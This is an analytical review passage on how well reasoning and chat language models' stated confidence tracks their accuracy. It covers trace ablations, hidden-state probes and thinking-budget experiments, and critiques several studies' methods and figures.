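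Psychologists face the same problem when they compare people's confidence in their answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied a method from psychology to language models. For tasks with two possible answers, a quantity called $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two apart. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Their ratio,

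$$M_\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'},$$

measures how much of the information available for the answer also went into the confidence. A value of 1 means all of it.

The study tested GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with thinking off, and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. Each model answered at least 10,000 items per task. AUROC and $d'$ had a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and the DeepSeek model, AUROC changed from task to task while the ratio did not change significantly. In one comparison between different models on different tasks, one model had the higher AUROC and the other had the higher ratio.

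GPT-5's ratio was higher than the DeepSeek model's by 0.16 when classifying sentences as positive or negative, and by 0.21 when classifying text as speech or writing. This hints that the reasoning model has an advantage beyond higher accuracy. However, the two models come from different developers, and the Mistral model's ratio did not differ significantly from GPT-5's on the first task. The method is also poorly suited to the main reasoning tests. Servajean and Servajean note that its assumptions may fail for questions with more than two possible answers, and that some researchers avoid using it for such questions.

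### Comparisons at equal accuracy

A simpler way to remove the effect of accuracy is to compare models that get the same share of questions right. In Yoon and colleagues' results, GLM-4 and the reasoning model GLM-Z1 both answered 40.2% of 1,000 questions correctly on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE, 0.327 against 0.460. Its average confidence was at most 0.73, compared with at most 0.86 for GLM-4, so it was less overconfident. Its AUROC was also higher, 0.572 against 0.516, but it was still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

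Reasoning models are not always better calibrated than chat models of equal accuracy. Zeng and colleagues compared three 32-billion-parameter models on the factual questions that all three attempted. Accuracy was almost the same, yet the chat model had the lowest ECE. Differences in accuracy therefore can't explain the chat model's lower ECE or mask a calibration gain from reasoning.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 and the chat model GPT-4.1 nano both answered 94.4% of 108 diagnostic questions correctly, with AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.873 respectively. Each made only six mistakes, so a different confidence value on one of them could change which model has the higher AUROC.

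Two models with equal accuracy may succeed on different questions. One might fail on obscure questions, where it is easy to state low confidence, and the other on questions that look simple. A stricter comparison would use only the questions on which both models gave the same answer, whether right or wrong. The models would then have the same accuracy on the same questions, so any difference in ECE, Brier score or AUROC could come only from their stated confidence. Researchers who kept the models' outputs could do this without running the models again.

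This would work well on TriviaQA, where the paired models have similar accuracy and probably share many answers, but badly on AIME. Qwen2.5-32B solved fewer than one AIME problem in ten, and two models rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so almost all of the few shared answers would be correct. That would leave too few shared mistakes to test whether either model could recognise them.

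## Whether thinking itself produces the better estimate

A reasoning model differs from a chat model in its training and in the trace it writes, so we can't tell from benchmark scores alone which one improves its stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues argue that the slow thinking in the trace is responsible. They tested this in three experiments on TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

These experiments are good evidence that the text of a trace affects the confidence a model states after it, but they don't show how. Thinking might generate new information about whether the answer is right, or it might only bring out information already in the model's internal activations.

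### Confidence at successive points in the trace

One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The researchers ended R1-Distill-Qwen's trace early at different points and had the model state its answer and confidence immediately. Its answer was "Cleisthenes", which is correct, at every point, but its stated confidence kept changing. It rose when the trace reached the fact that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again once Pericles was ruled out.

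They then cut every trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and fitted a straight line to each score over the 11 points. Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models. The researchers cut the chat models' step-by-step answers in the same way and mostly found no significant trend. On NonambigQA, the chat models' Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

The paper reports the slopes of these lines, apparently per tenth of the trace. R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy slope on TriviaQA is 0.003, for example, and its accuracy rose by 0.030 between no trace and the full trace. Multiplying each slope by ten gives the approximate change over a whole trace. Adding the changes in accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of the change in average confidence, on the assumption that the model is overconfident throughout:

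| Model, TriviaQA | Type | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence (estimate) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | chat | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | reasoning | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| GLM-4 | chat | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| GLM-Z1 | reasoning | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.07 | +0.26 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | chat | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| EXAONE-Deep | reasoning | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.10 | +0.26 |
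| Qwen3 | thinking off | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 | thinking on | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.05 |

Writing out ordinary steps seems to have made most of the chat models more confident, whether or not their answers improved. The reasoning models became less confident as they thought, even though their answers improved slightly. Higher accuracy can still account for much of their lower ECE. GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by about nine percentage points over its trace, which could explain more than half of its drop in ECE.

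Some of the slopes may be wrong. In at least one electronic version of the preprint, GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep have identical ECE, Brier score and AUROC slopes on TriviaQA, although their accuracy slopes differ. Qwen3 with thinking on has the same accuracy, ECE and AUROC slopes on both datasets. These matches could be chance, since the slopes are rounded to three decimals, but the preprint also contains a row that is almost certainly a copy of another. R1-Distill-Qwen's slopes are more trustworthy because they agree with separate measurements.

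The reasoning models also started from a low level. With no trace, R1-Distill-Qwen had an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA, below the 0.769 of Qwen2.5-Instruct. If the GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep slopes are right, these two models' confidence was close to useless before they began to think. Developers train reasoning models to answer after a trace, so answering without one is unfamiliar, and some of the improvement along the trace may only be recovery from that disadvantage.

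A fairer comparison is between the reasoning model at the end of its trace and the chat model at its best. Qwen2.5-Instruct had an estimated ECE of about 0.09 on TriviaQA before it wrote any reasoning (see table). R1-Distill-Qwen ended at 0.042, so it was still better calibrated, but the gap was smaller than the published 0.087.

### Removing parts of the trace

Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to find out which parts matter, then had the model state its answer and confidence again. They first removed the closing passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the remaining text in two ways. One version left out hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept every step. The other kept only the steps that led directly to the final answer.

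| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without confidence reasoning | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.494 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Also without hedging phrases | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Also without non-linear reasoning | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
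| No trace | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.457 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the passage about confidence raised ECE slightly on TriviaQA and lowered it slightly on NonambigQA. This is surprising, since no other part of the trace addresses how confident the model is. The model's estimate depended far more on what it had written about the trivia question.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-linear reasoning matters most. However, their prompt for making a trace linear also told GPT-4.1 to delete expressions of uncertainty, so the linear version lacks hedging phrases too. Both rewrites started from the trace without confidence reasoning, so the correct baseline for TriviaQA is an ECE of 0.063, not 0.042. From that baseline, removing the hedges raised ECE by 0.046, and removing the alternatives and backtracking as well raised it by another 0.052. On NonambigQA, the two steps added 0.075 and 0.079.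 Hedging phrases and non-linear reasoning therefore contributed about equally to calibration.

Removing the hedges raised AUROC, meaning the model's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, although the hedges had kept that confidence at a suitable level overall. Without them, the model stated almost nothing but 95% or 65% on TriviaQA. Removing the non-linear reasoning then lowered AUROC by 0.103 on TriviaQA and 0.056 on NonambigQA.

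This may not prove that exploring alternatives produces the estimate, because pruning a trace down to its direct line leaves only text that supports the answer. In the original trace about the Order of the Elephant, the model considers several countries and expresses doubts about Denmark. The linear version contains little more than a statement that people associate the order with Denmark and its royal family, followed by the conclusion. Anyone who read only that version would be more confident in the answer. A model that had never explored any alternatives might also become more confident after reading a one-sided note from someone else.

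The edited traces are also shorter than the originals, and another model wrote them. The researchers checked 100 samples of each kind and found that all of the linear versions and 91 of the versions without hedges met their criteria for a faithful edit. That rules out careless editing, but the shorter length or unfamiliar style could still have affected the results. A useful control would delete the same amount of text at random, or remove supporting evidence and keep the alternatives.

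Even so, the experiment shows that the answer alone doesn't determine the model's stated confidence. Accuracy on NonambigQA was 49.4% before either edit and 50.0% with the hedge-free trace and with the linear trace, but the upper limit on average confidence rose from 68% to 84% as the edits accumulated. The model's stated confidence must therefore depend heavily on the text in its context.

The objection can't easily explain the fall in AUROC. If the model wrote about alternatives equally often for right and wrong answers, removing those passages would raise its confidence on all answers without harming its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Since that ability fell, the deleted passages must have contained evidence about which answers were wrong.

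### Chat models with example traces

If slow thinking improves stated confidence, a chat model should benefit from it too. Yoon and colleagues took three traces that R1-Distill-Qwen had written for other TriviaQA questions and put them in the chat models' prompts as examples to follow. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three chat models on both datasets.

The paper measures these gains against a version of the chat models that assessed its confidence in a second turn, and this version did worse than the single-turn one in most cases. The stricter comparison is with the single-turn results:

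| NonambigQA | Score | Chat model, two turns | Chat model, one turn | Chat model with example traces | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | ECE | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| | AUROC | 0.658 | 0.720 | 0.696 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | ECE | 0.338 | 0.246 | 0.126 | 0.209 |
| | AUROC | 0.573 | 0.643 | 0.715 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | ECE | 0.326 | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.288 |
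| | AUROC | 0.670 | 0.721 | 0.759 | 0.743 |

The gains were smaller, and the examples lowered AUROC for Qwen2.5-Instruct, the only exception on either dataset. GLM-4 gained the most. With the examples, its ECE was 0.126, well below GLM-Z1's 0.209. EXAONE-3.5-Instruct also did slightly better than its reasoning counterpart, while Qwen2.5-Instruct narrowed the gap with its counterpart but did not close it.

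Of the three experiments, this one provides the strongest evidence about training. GLM-4 received no reasoning training between the two measurements, yet it matched or beat GLM-Z1, which had received it. Three examples were enough to bring out in GLM-4 whatever GLM-Z1 had learned about expressing confidence on factual questions.

The experiment doesn't isolate slow thinking as fully as Yoon and colleagues claim in their abstract, because the examples also differ from a chat model's usual writing in tone and length. R1-Distill-Qwen's traces are full of doubt, and a chat model may copy the doubt along with the method. GLM-4's average confidence on NonambigQA fell from at most 93% with two turns to at most 75% with the examples, and a more cautious tone alone could have caused much of that drop. The rise in AUROC is harder to explain by tone, because sounding equally doubtful about everything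 would not help a model separate right answers from wrong ones. Three examples of hedged but linear reasoning would have served as a control.

### Thinking as a form of sampling

Podolak and Verma proposed an explanation for why a trace helps in *Read Your Own Mind*, which appeared in May 2025. They started from semantic entropy, a refined way of measuring agreement between repeated answers to the same question. The researcher groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they spread over the groups. With $p_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$,

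$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

If ten samples all name Denmark, even in different words, the entropy is zero. If five name Denmark, three Sweden and two Norway, it is 1.03. A high value means the model would often have given a different answer, which is a sign that the one it gave may be wrong.

Semantic entropy gave reliable estimates for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model, whereas the confidence the model stated straight after an answer was regularly too high. Podolak and Verma suspected that the difference came from the extra computation used to generate repeated answers, which explores what else the model might have said. A long reasoning trace could do the same within a single reply.

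The study tested this on 270 questions, some of which required only recalling a fact and others mathematics. Without thinking, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of thinking, the AUROC was 0.80. The standard error of each figure is roughly 0.03 to 0.04 at this sample size, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The study also compared semantic entropy with a thinking trace of about 220 tokens, so that both methods used about the same number of tokens.

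The result fits two hypotheses. The self-sampling hypothesis is that a model has to write out alternatives before it can estimate its confidence, and the number it states summarises how plausible they were compared with its answer. The inner-state hypothesis is that the model's activations already contain an estimate that the model can put into words, and thinking only makes this easier.

To test whether stated confidence draws on a latent signal, Podolak and Verma gave the reasoning traces to a separate reader model, which had no access to the activations of the model that wrote them. The reader arrived at very similar confidence values. Podolak and Verma take this to mean that the stated number may be only a statistic of the alternatives in the text, and that there is no latent signal for the model to use.

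The reader's success is weaker evidence than it seems. Traces often include a statement of confidence. The one about the Order of the Elephant ends with "I'm fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure", and a reader could turn that into a number without weighing any alternatives. The reader's list of options also included the correct answer, so its own knowledge may have helped. If an inner signal causes the model to write doubts into its trace, a reader could detect that signal from the text, but it would also be present in the activations.

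In a trace, the model can also raise an alternative and then reject it, whereas independent samples can't affect each other. In the trace about the Order of the Elephant, it considers four other countries and rejects them all. Its stated confidence would be low if it reflected only the number of alternatives. The model must therefore give some alternatives more weight than others, which requires some judgement of how plausible each one is.

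### Confidence signals in hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. If the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is correct before the model has written out any alternatives, the claim that no latent signal exists is wrong.

The low AUROC without thinking doesn't show that such information is missing. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its AUROC was 0.554, almost the same as in Podolak and Verma's condition without thinking. Cacioli then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837 depending on the layer and token, and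 was highest for a middle layer at the last token of the answer.

The model had the information, but its stated confidence didn't convey it. Cacioli also tried to train the model to state it. He sampled ten answers per question and fine-tuned the model to give the share of correct answers as its confidence. The preregistered version failed because it left out questions the model usually got wrong, so it contained hardly any examples of low confidence. When he included those questions, AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions, without a thinking trace. A control model trained on the same confidence values in shuffled order stayed at chance.

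In this exploratory second attempt, the model stated almost only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. But the result shows that a model can learn to state a fairly informative confidence without first exploring alternatives in text. The fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* and the classifier that Liu and colleagues used to detect unanswerable problems also suggest this. A month before Podolak and Verma's paper, a study that Yoon and colleagues cite as *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* described a probe trained on the hidden states of reasoning models.

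A probe can, however, find information that the model never uses. It is trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and may learn which topics are difficult. Changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on stated confidence gives stronger evidence of whether the model uses the information.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google chat model, for its confidence without letting it reason first. The prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the model's own answer and a line break, followed by a request for one of Yoon and colleagues' confidence labels. The model's confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it was useful without a reasoning trace.

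The line break after the answer is the key to the experiment. A model's hidden state at one token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the model has no way to register that a request for confidence will follow. If its confidence is nevertheless present there, it must have computed it automatically along with the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with four kinds of intervention:

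- They calculated the direction in which hidden states differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and pushed the hidden state at the line break along it. The stated confidence rose or fell accordingly, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same push at the next token had no effect.
- They replaced the answer with meaningless average values, which reduced confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone brought part of the confidence back.
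- They replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident cases, and this partly disrupted the stated confidence.
- They moved the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Moving it in the other direction raised confidence, and swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

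The confidence information appeared later, in layers 30 to 35, at the colon directly before the model's label. The researchers conclude that the model forms an estimate next to the answer, stores it and retrieves it when asked. The stored estimate also predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone, so the model wasn't merely reporting those probabilities. The paper reports similar evidence for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

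These results contradict the claim that no latent signal exists, at least for the models tested. They don't show that the signal is as good as the one a reasoning model has after thinking. The interventions show that the hidden state drives the stated number, but that number can still be wrong. Restoring the line break recovered only part of the effect, so other mechanisms probably contribute.

Cacioli summarises two further studies from 2026 that may explain why a model fails to state what its hidden states contain. Miao and Ungar found that the signals for correctness and for stated confidence lie in independent directions, so one can change without the other. Zhao and colleagues identified specific circuits that inflate stated confidence in wrong answers. If so, a trace could help by giving the correctness signal another route to the output. The signal would influence which doubts and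 alternatives the model writes down, and the model would then base its stated confidence on that text. Kumaran and colleagues make the related point that something in the hidden states must cause a model to backtrack before the words "wait, maybe" appear.

The two hypotheses are therefore compatible. Self-sampling describes what the text contributes, and hidden states can determine what goes into the text. It is still unclear how much a trace adds to the information the model had at the start.

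### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to train a probe on a reasoning model's hidden states just before the trace begins, and again at each of the points where Yoon and colleagues cut their traces. The test should include only questions on which the model would give the same answer at every point, so that better answers can't affect the comparison. If the first probe predicts correctness as well as the final stated confidence does, thinking has only made existing information easier to state. If the probes improve along the trace, thinking has produced new information. Researchers would have to train and test the probes on different topics, because a probe could otherwise succeed by learning which topics are hard.

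A stricter version of the reader experiment would show whether the text contains everything the model uses to judge its confidence. Researchers could remove explicit statements of confidence from each trace and replace the candidate answers with letters, so that the reader couldn't rely on its own knowledge. If the reader's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the original model's did, that would strongly support the self-sampling account. If the original model's confidence still predicted which answers were right among traces the reader had rated equally, the model would have to be using something beyond the text.

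Researchers could also add alternatives instead of removing them. They could take questions that a model reliably answers correctly and insert a passage into each trace that considers three wrong answers and finds no reason to prefer them. The model should become much less confident if it estimates its confidence only from the alternatives in the trace, but its confidence should hardly change if it relies on a strong internal estimate. Unlike pruning, this edit leaves the supporting text in place, so it avoids the main objection to Yoon and colleagues' ablation.

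## Whether longer thinking helps or harms

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately after a full trace than without one. But an even longer trace may not help more. Mei and colleagues warn in their abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", and other researchers have given similar warnings.

Claims about longer reasoning rest on three kinds of comparison. Some studies compare thinking with no thinking, as in the cut traces of the previous section. Others repeat the same questions with a larger thinking budget. Still others leave the budget alone and compare questions on which the model wrote a lot with those on which it wrote little. Unlike the budget experiments, which keep the questions the same, this last comparison is observational, and the questions with long traces are often harder.

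A thinking budget only limits how long a model can think. A model with a budget of 24,000 tokens may stop after 500, so if a study reports budgets but not trace lengths, readers can't tell how much thinking the model did.

### Larger budgets for o3-mini and Claude

Mei and colleagues varied the thinking budget only for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since R1 and Gemini did not support this well enough. They estimated how many thinking tokens o3-mini uses at its low, medium and high effort levels, then gave Claude budgets of the same size. For each dataset, they report the average of the two models' results.

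Averaged over the datasets, more thinking raised accuracy and lowered expected calibration error (ECE), which sits awkwardly with the abstract. The abstract's warning comes from a closer look at individual datasets and at wrong answers:

| Dataset | Accuracy, from low to high effort | ECE, from low to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | up 10.8 points | down 5.5 points |
| StrategyQA | little change | little change |
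| SimpleQA | small rise | much larger rise |

Confidence probably rose on GPQA as well as on SimpleQA. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence on GPQA rose by 10.8 − 5.5 = 5.3 points. Calibration improved because accuracy rose by about twice as much. On SimpleQA, where thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned, confidence rose with little gain in accuracy.

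The accuracy gain on GPQA may be overstated. With larger budgets, the models more often failed to give their answer in the required format, especially on science questions, where the traces are full of equations. If the researchers scored only correctly formatted replies and the failures were mostly on hard questions, excluding those questions would account for part of the gain.

Mei and colleagues also found that with more thinking, more answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, while accuracy fell among answers in the 90% to 95% range. Accuracy in that range can fall without any answer getting worse, because answers whose confidence rises from 80% to 92% lower the average if they are less accurate than the answers already there. But the fall does mean that the models' higher confidence in those answers was not fully justified.

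### Questions that stay wrong

The researchers then looked only at questions that a model answered incorrectly at all three effort levels. On these, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Since accuracy is zero in every bin, ECE is simply the average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \bar{c}.$$

o3-mini became 7 points more confident in answers that were still wrong. Mei and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces a model's flawed thinking. They compare this to earlier research in which people with more time to think became more confident even when their answers stayed the same.

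The choice of questions limits what this result can show. On questions a model always gets wrong, any rise in confidence counts as harm. On questions it always gets right, the same rise would count as an improvement. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer with a small budget and 87% with a large one:

| Questions | Accuracy, small budget | Accuracy, large budget | ECE, small budget | ECE, large budget |
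|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 always right | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 20 right only with the large budget | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 40 always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| All 100 | 40% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.27 |

This invented model shows the same 7-point rise as o3-mini on the questions it always gets wrong, but its calibration over all questions is much better with the large thinking budget. Looking only at those questions leaves out every answer that extra thinking corrected.

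Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC or how much o3-mini's confidence rose on the questions it always got right, so their results can't show whether extra thinking made its confidence more useful for spotting mistakes. If confidence on those questions rose by more than 7 points, it became more useful, even though confidence in the mistakes rose too. If it rose by less, it became less useful. A smaller rise is quite possible, because a model that already states 95% confidence in its correct answers has little room to go higher.

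Claude's smaller rise suggests that the effect varies between reasoning models. However, the comparison covers only two models, and Claude's budgets were only estimated to match o3-mini's effort levels.

### Judging how sure the experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is the best-known warning against long reasoning. Its dataset, ClimateX, contains 8,094 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The reports' authors marked each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model is given a statement without its label and has to guess which one the experts chose. The researchers did not ask models how confident they were in their own answers.

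The researchers converted the four labels to scores from 0 to 3. They call a model overconfident if its average guess is higher than the experts' average. To study the effect of thinking, they took Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied its budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens on 300 test statements:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Share of labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192 | up to 45.0% |
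| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

Gemini's average guess was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. The researchers repeated the test on 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had graded by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. In this test, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think.

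The changes in accuracy on ClimateX are small. The early gain is 10 of 300 statements, which could easily be chance given a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. The later drop of 28 statements is harder to dismiss, although it is the difference between the best and worst of many budgets.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration. But the overconfidence figures in their text cover only the first few hundred tokens, so they mostly describe the step from no thinking to a little thinking. Accuracy on ClimateX was the same at the largest thinking budget as at zero.

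This test records a model's guess of the level the experts chose, but not how confident the model is in that guess. A model could be almost certain that the experts chose "low", or have serious doubts about its guess of "very high", so the study can't show whether Gemini became overconfident in its own answers. It does suggest that a model may judge the evidence for a claim to be stronger after thinking about it. The same could happen when the claim is the model's own answer, but that needs a separate test.

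The same paper's wider comparison also gives little reason to blame reasoning models in general. On the scale from 0 to 3, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed only 0.066 too high on average, compared with 0.283 for GPT-4o and 0.230 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both chat models.

Lacombe and colleagues argue that access to information matters more than thinking, because web search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 88.3%. This is plausible for factual questions, but their test may exaggerate the benefit of search. The IPCC reports are online with the labels printed after the statements, so the model could have looked up the answers.

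Later papers have overstated what the study measured. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) cites it as evidence that extended reasoning increases confidence in incorrect intermediate hypotheses, an effect the experiment did not examine. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the result as worse confidence calibration without mentioning that the confidence is the experts'.

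### A chat model told to reason more

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning beyond some budget makes a model overconfident. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, on 47 trick questions and asked how confident it was in its own answers. One question was whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. The model wrongly answered yes with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and after reasoning briefly.

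Each budget was only an instruction in the prompt to answer directly, to write two or three sentences first, to work step by step, or to try several approaches and check the work. A follow-up message asked for a confidence from 0 to 1.

The paper describes three regimes:

- With a little reasoning, the model catches simple slips, and calibration improves.
- Around a critical budget, it has locked in a first guess and found arguments for it, so calibration is at its worst.
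- With much more reasoning, it sometimes escapes a wrong start, and calibration improves again.

This account conflicts with the paper's own formal definition of calibration drift, in which ECE is lowest at the critical budget and rises after it. The published results fit neither version well:

| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Average confidence (calculated) | Published ECE |
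|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The published values for expected calibration error (ECE) can't be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, yet for answers given without reasoning, the table gives an ECE of 0.044 and a difference of 0.493. Averaging over the study's three runs doesn't explain this, because this minimum applies to each run. The paper's main finding, that light reasoning gives the worst calibration, depends entirely on these ECE values.

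The other columns suggest a simpler explanation. The model was almost always close to certain, and between no reasoning and heavy reasoning its average confidence rose by only about three points, while its accuracy rose by 28. Light reasoning halved the model's overconfidence. Medium reasoning did somewhat worse, but with so few questions the difference may be due to chance.

Even these figures are uncertain, since only 574 of 1,368 replies (42%) contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that an unsure model may be more likely to hedge than to give a number, which would leave too many confident answers in the sample. They call their evidence preliminary. They tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, only without reasoning, so the study can't show whether drift occurs in larger models. It also included no reasoning models.

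The idea of lock-in is still worth testing. In the paper's theoretical model, the first guess never changes and each later step is likely to support it, so confidence grows as the reasoning gets longer while accuracy stays the same. This pattern fits most of Yoon and colleagues' chat models, but not their reasoning models, which can backtrack and became less confident as their reasoning went on.

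### Making a model continue

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether a reasoning model benefits from thinking past the point where it would normally stop. They used budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes in detail. When the model generates the marker that ends its trace, the program replaces it with the word "Wait", so the model continues reasoning. This technique had made the reasoning model s1-32B more accurate on hard reasoning tasks.

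On NonambigQA, the extra rounds of thinking did not reliably improve the Brier score. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the quality of slow thinking matters more than its quantity. A simpler possible explanation is that a model answering a question about a single fact runs out of relevant things to remember well before its first trace ends, so adding "Wait" makes the trace longer without giving the model anything new to consider. The result might differ on mathematics problems, where another check can uncover a real error.

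The null result also makes it risky to extrapolate the trend from the cut traces past the point where the model would stop on its own.

### Why short traces go with high confidence

Zeng and colleagues studied the traces that models wrote with their budget unchanged. On GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, answers with longer traces were less often correct and came with lower stated confidence. The fall in confidence was steepest for R1.

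At first sight, this contradicts Mei and colleagues, who found higher confidence with more thinking. The likely explanation is question difficulty. A hard question makes a model write more and also makes it less sure, so long traces and low confidence appear together even if neither causes the other. Here is an invented example:

| Question | Budget | Trace length (tokens) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
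| Easy | small | 1,000 | 90% |
| Easy | large | 2,000 | 93% |
| Hard | small | 6,000 | 60% |
| Hard | large | 12,000 | 68% |

The larger budget raises confidence on each question, but at either budget, the question with the longer trace has the lower confidence. A researcher who compared different questions would therefore find that longer traces go with lower confidence, while one who changed the budget would find the opposite.

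Zeng and colleagues suggest that models may register that they are failing as they write long traces. Their data are consistent with this but don't control for difficulty, so a model could equally have recognised a hard question from the start. One way to tell these apart is to compare attempts at the same question, which is possible with their data because they ran every AIME and LiveBench question five times with some randomness. If the longest of a model's five attempts at a question also tended to have the lowest confidence, difficulty could not be the whole explanation.

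Trace length had less effect on calibration. ECE was fairly stable for traces of up to 10,000 tokens. Since accuracy fell with length, confidence must have fallen by a similar amount, at least if the models were overconfident throughout. Beyond 10,000 tokens, ECE rose modestly for the smaller models because their confidence fell less than their accuracy. R1's ECE stayed lower because its confidence dropped further. A very long trace from a small model is therefore a reason to trust the answer less than its stated confidence suggests.

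### When more thinking lowers overconfidence

Extra thinking reduces overconfidence when it raises accuracy more than confidence, or lowers confidence more than accuracy. On GPQA, o3-mini and Claude gained about 11 points of accuracy and perhaps 5 of confidence. On SimpleQA, they gained confidence but little accuracy. The effect of extra thinking therefore depends heavily on whether it can still improve the model's answer.

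*GIM* (2026) suggests where longer thinking helps newer models. It estimates the ability of several commercial models on a common scale, treating each effort level as a separate test-taker. Between low and high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 units and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62. In the simplest version of such a scale, a gain of 0.92 raises a 50% chance of success to about 72%. Averaged across models, going from medium to high effort added 0.26 units for logical reasoning but only about 0.12 for world knowledge. GPT-5.4 Pro's estimated ability barely rose between its two highest effort settings.

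*GIM* contains no confidence data. But if confidence keeps rising with effort, as it seems to have done for o3-mini and Claude, overconfidence is most likely to grow on factual questions and at effort levels where accuracy has stopped improving.

Training can change how a model's stated confidence responds to longer thinking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compared a model with and without an extra round of fine-tuning on calibrated confidence before reinforcement learning. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the fine-tuning lowered ECE from 0.227 to 0.110, and it also lowered ECE at every other budget tested. Accuracy was about the same, so most of the improvement must have come from changes in the model's stated confidence.

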